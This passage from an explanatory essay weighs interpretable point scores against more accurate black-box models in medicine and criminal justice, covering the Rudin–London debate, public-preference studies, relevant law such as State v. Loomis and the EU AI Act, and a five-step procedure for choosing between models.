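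The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

That worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to train a readable model of the same kind as the explainable boosting machine tested in Kentucky. It gave lower risks to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The original rules did not contain the chest pain pattern, as Caruana points out in a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, so reading one model does not reveal everything that another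 has learned from the same data.

The newer model also had the highest AUC on its dataset, 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best black box in the comparison and 0.843 for logistic regression. But like the Kentucky model, it is not a point score.

### Readable by default, or accuracy first?

Rudin and the philosopher Alex John London published opposing answers in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe both in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable model can be as accurate, and she expects such cases to be rare when the data are tables of meaningful variables.

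Rudin's rule works well when the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes is close to zero, but it is hard to apply when the gap is larger. Nobody can search every kind of interpretable model, and an optimality certificate covers only one kind under one set of limits. While the search continues, patients or defendants bear the extra mistakes. The rule also sets no minimum gap that would justify a black box, so taken literally, it would allow one that caught a single extra case in 10,000.

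London puts accuracy first, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. A less accurate model puts them at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

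The comparison with drugs also counts against black boxes. Regulators normally approve a drug after trials in which patients who took it did better, while a high AUC shows only that a model ranked past patients well. The pneumonia network had a high AUC. London's supporters can reply that nobody had validated it for deciding whom to send home, and that it should have been tested in a trial of that decision. But such a trial might have revealed the danger only by sending asthma patients home, whereas people found it without harming anyone by reading a list of rules.

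Hatherley and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not make patients healthier, because doctors have to understand a prediction and act on it. A black box's higher AUC does not help patients if doctors ignore it. There is some evidence that people ignore advice they find opaque. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people avoided a program's joke recommendations if they found the program opaque, even when they knew that it outperformed humans. However, choosing a joke is very different from choosing a treatment, so the result may not apply to doctors.

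A more direct test gives less support to simple models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a model with two or eight inputs, and showed some of them the model's weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were not doctors or judges, so the result may not apply to point scores in hospitals and courts, but it shows that a model can be easy to understand without leading to better decisions.

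Many writers therefore prefer to decide case by case. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits and object only to preferring accuracy in every case. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, concludes that the argument against black boxes is convincing when they act on their own, but not for medical AI in general. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work in new settings or for doctors and machines to decide well together.

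The ability to contest a score matters more in criminal justice than in medicine. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, and later tests often show whether the model was correct. A defendant has good reason to dispute a high score, and if the court keeps that person in prison because of it, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

Deciding case by case leaves a lot of discretion to whoever is choosing. A company that sells a secret model can always argue that its own case is special, so the approach is credible only if the people responsible state their criteria before they see the results.

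### What members of the public prefer

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, selected to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days questioning experts and discussing the issue, then chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. The table shows how all 36 jurors voted.

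| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For decisions about strokes and kidneys, jurors thought mainly of the lives accuracy would save. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came out. In criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that offenders could learn what to change and people could spot bias in the system.

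The contrast may partly reflect the choice of witnesses. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes. In the others, they heard from people who might use the systems, such as recruiters, but not from people the decisions would affect. The systems also ranged from worse to better than human experts, so the votes don't show how jurors would treat a loss of 0.01 in AUC.

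Doctors may feel differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it.

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. People rated the importance of being able to explain an AI system at about 3.7 out of 5 on average across 20 uses. In the first study, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. People still rated explanations as important when the system was 90% accurate.

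Their preferences changed when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability. In two of the studies, 112 and 1,344 Americans moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but unexplainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. However, judging by the reported statistics, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have favoured explainability. The choice was also extreme, because a system with no accuracy is useless even if it is completely explainable.

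The two sets of results appear to conflict, since jurors wanted explanations in criminal justice, where the stakes are high. But the slider studies included no decisions about crime. They covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. People may accept an unexplained decision more readily when it helps them than when it punishes them. Both sets of results also predate the wide use of AI chatbots, which may have changed people's views.

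### What the law requires

American courts have allowed judges to consider risk scores whose method is secret. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, citing his high COMPAS score among other factors. *When an Algorithm Helps Send You to Prison* explains that Loomis challenged the use of the score as a violation of his right to an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine the sentence. It also required that judges receive a written warning about the score's limits, including the secrecy of its method. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

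A legislature can also bar officials from overriding a score. ProPublica describes a Louisiana law that denies thousands of prisoners early release because of a score called TIGER, which focuses on facts they cannot change. A prisoner whose data are correct would gain nothing from seeing how the score was calculated, because the parole board could not act on any objection.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan. A point score makes this easy, since the lender can list the answers that lost the applicant the most points.

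In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021 that an explicit right to an explanation appeared only in a non-binding part of the text. But in a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company applied to their data.

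The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats many systems used in policing, courts and medical devices as high-risk. Their makers must document them, state how accurate they are, allow for human oversight and make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. People can ask for an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

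The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and August 2028 for products. Anyone introducing a score in Europe should check which dates are in force.

None of these laws requires a point score or sets a minimum AUC. A black-box model can comply with the AI Act if its makers meet their duties under it. A score that a nurse adds up on paper is probably not an AI system under the Act, although software that calculates the same score may be.

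### A procedure for choosing

An agency can make the choice in five steps:

1. **Set the threshold and the costs of errors.** The agency should ask the people whom the decisions will affect, and decide how many extra misses it would accept in return for a readable score. Drug researchers set a similar limit in advance when they test a treatment that is safer than the usual one but may work less well.
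2. **Fit both kinds of model.** The analyst should try point scores of several lengths, a longer readable model and a well-tuned black box, using the same people and the same original inputs.
3. **Measure the gap at the chosen threshold.** This requires new cases, preferably from another place or a later year. The analyst should report the uncertainty, check calibration and compare the errors in different groups.
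4. **Inspect the model and its inputs.** Experts should look for patterns like the asthma rule, and staff should check a sample of records for wrong entries. Most accuracy tests ignore wrong entries because they treat the recorded inputs as correct.
5. **Choose, and publish the reasons.**

Suppose a hospital would accept 20 extra misses per 1,000 positive cases. It tests a point score and a black box on 200 positive cases, with thresholds that give both the same false positive rate. Both models catch 132. The black box alone catches another 15, and the point score alone another 8. The point score therefore misses 7 more cases than the black box, or 35 more per 1,000.

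That is above the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 fewer misses per 1,000 to 82 more, so the hospital can't yet tell whether the loss is acceptable. With about 1,100 positive cases, the interval would shrink to roughly 20 misses per 1,000 on either side of the estimate.

If the whole interval lay below the limit, the hospital should use the point score. If it lay above, the hospital could add a few inputs and test again, since longer scores closed much of the gap in intensive care. A black box would be justified if the gap remained and a trial showed that patients did better with the black box. While the answer is uncertain, the hospital could show doctors the results of a simple and a complex model side by side, as van der Veer and colleagues suggest. It would then need a rule for when the two disagree.

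The limit of 20 should reflect how many mistakes people would catch by reading the score. Suppose a point score misses 20 more positive cases per 1,000 than a more accurate model. If checking the score's arithmetic and inputs caught 20 positive cases per 1,000 that the hospital would otherwise miss, the two would miss the same number overall. Few agencies know how many cases such checks would catch, but they could estimate it by recording every correction that staff or patients make.

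The published reasons should include the limit, the measured gap with its interval, the models the agency rejected and the names of the people who decided. A patient or defendant who objects can then dispute a particular number or judgement.
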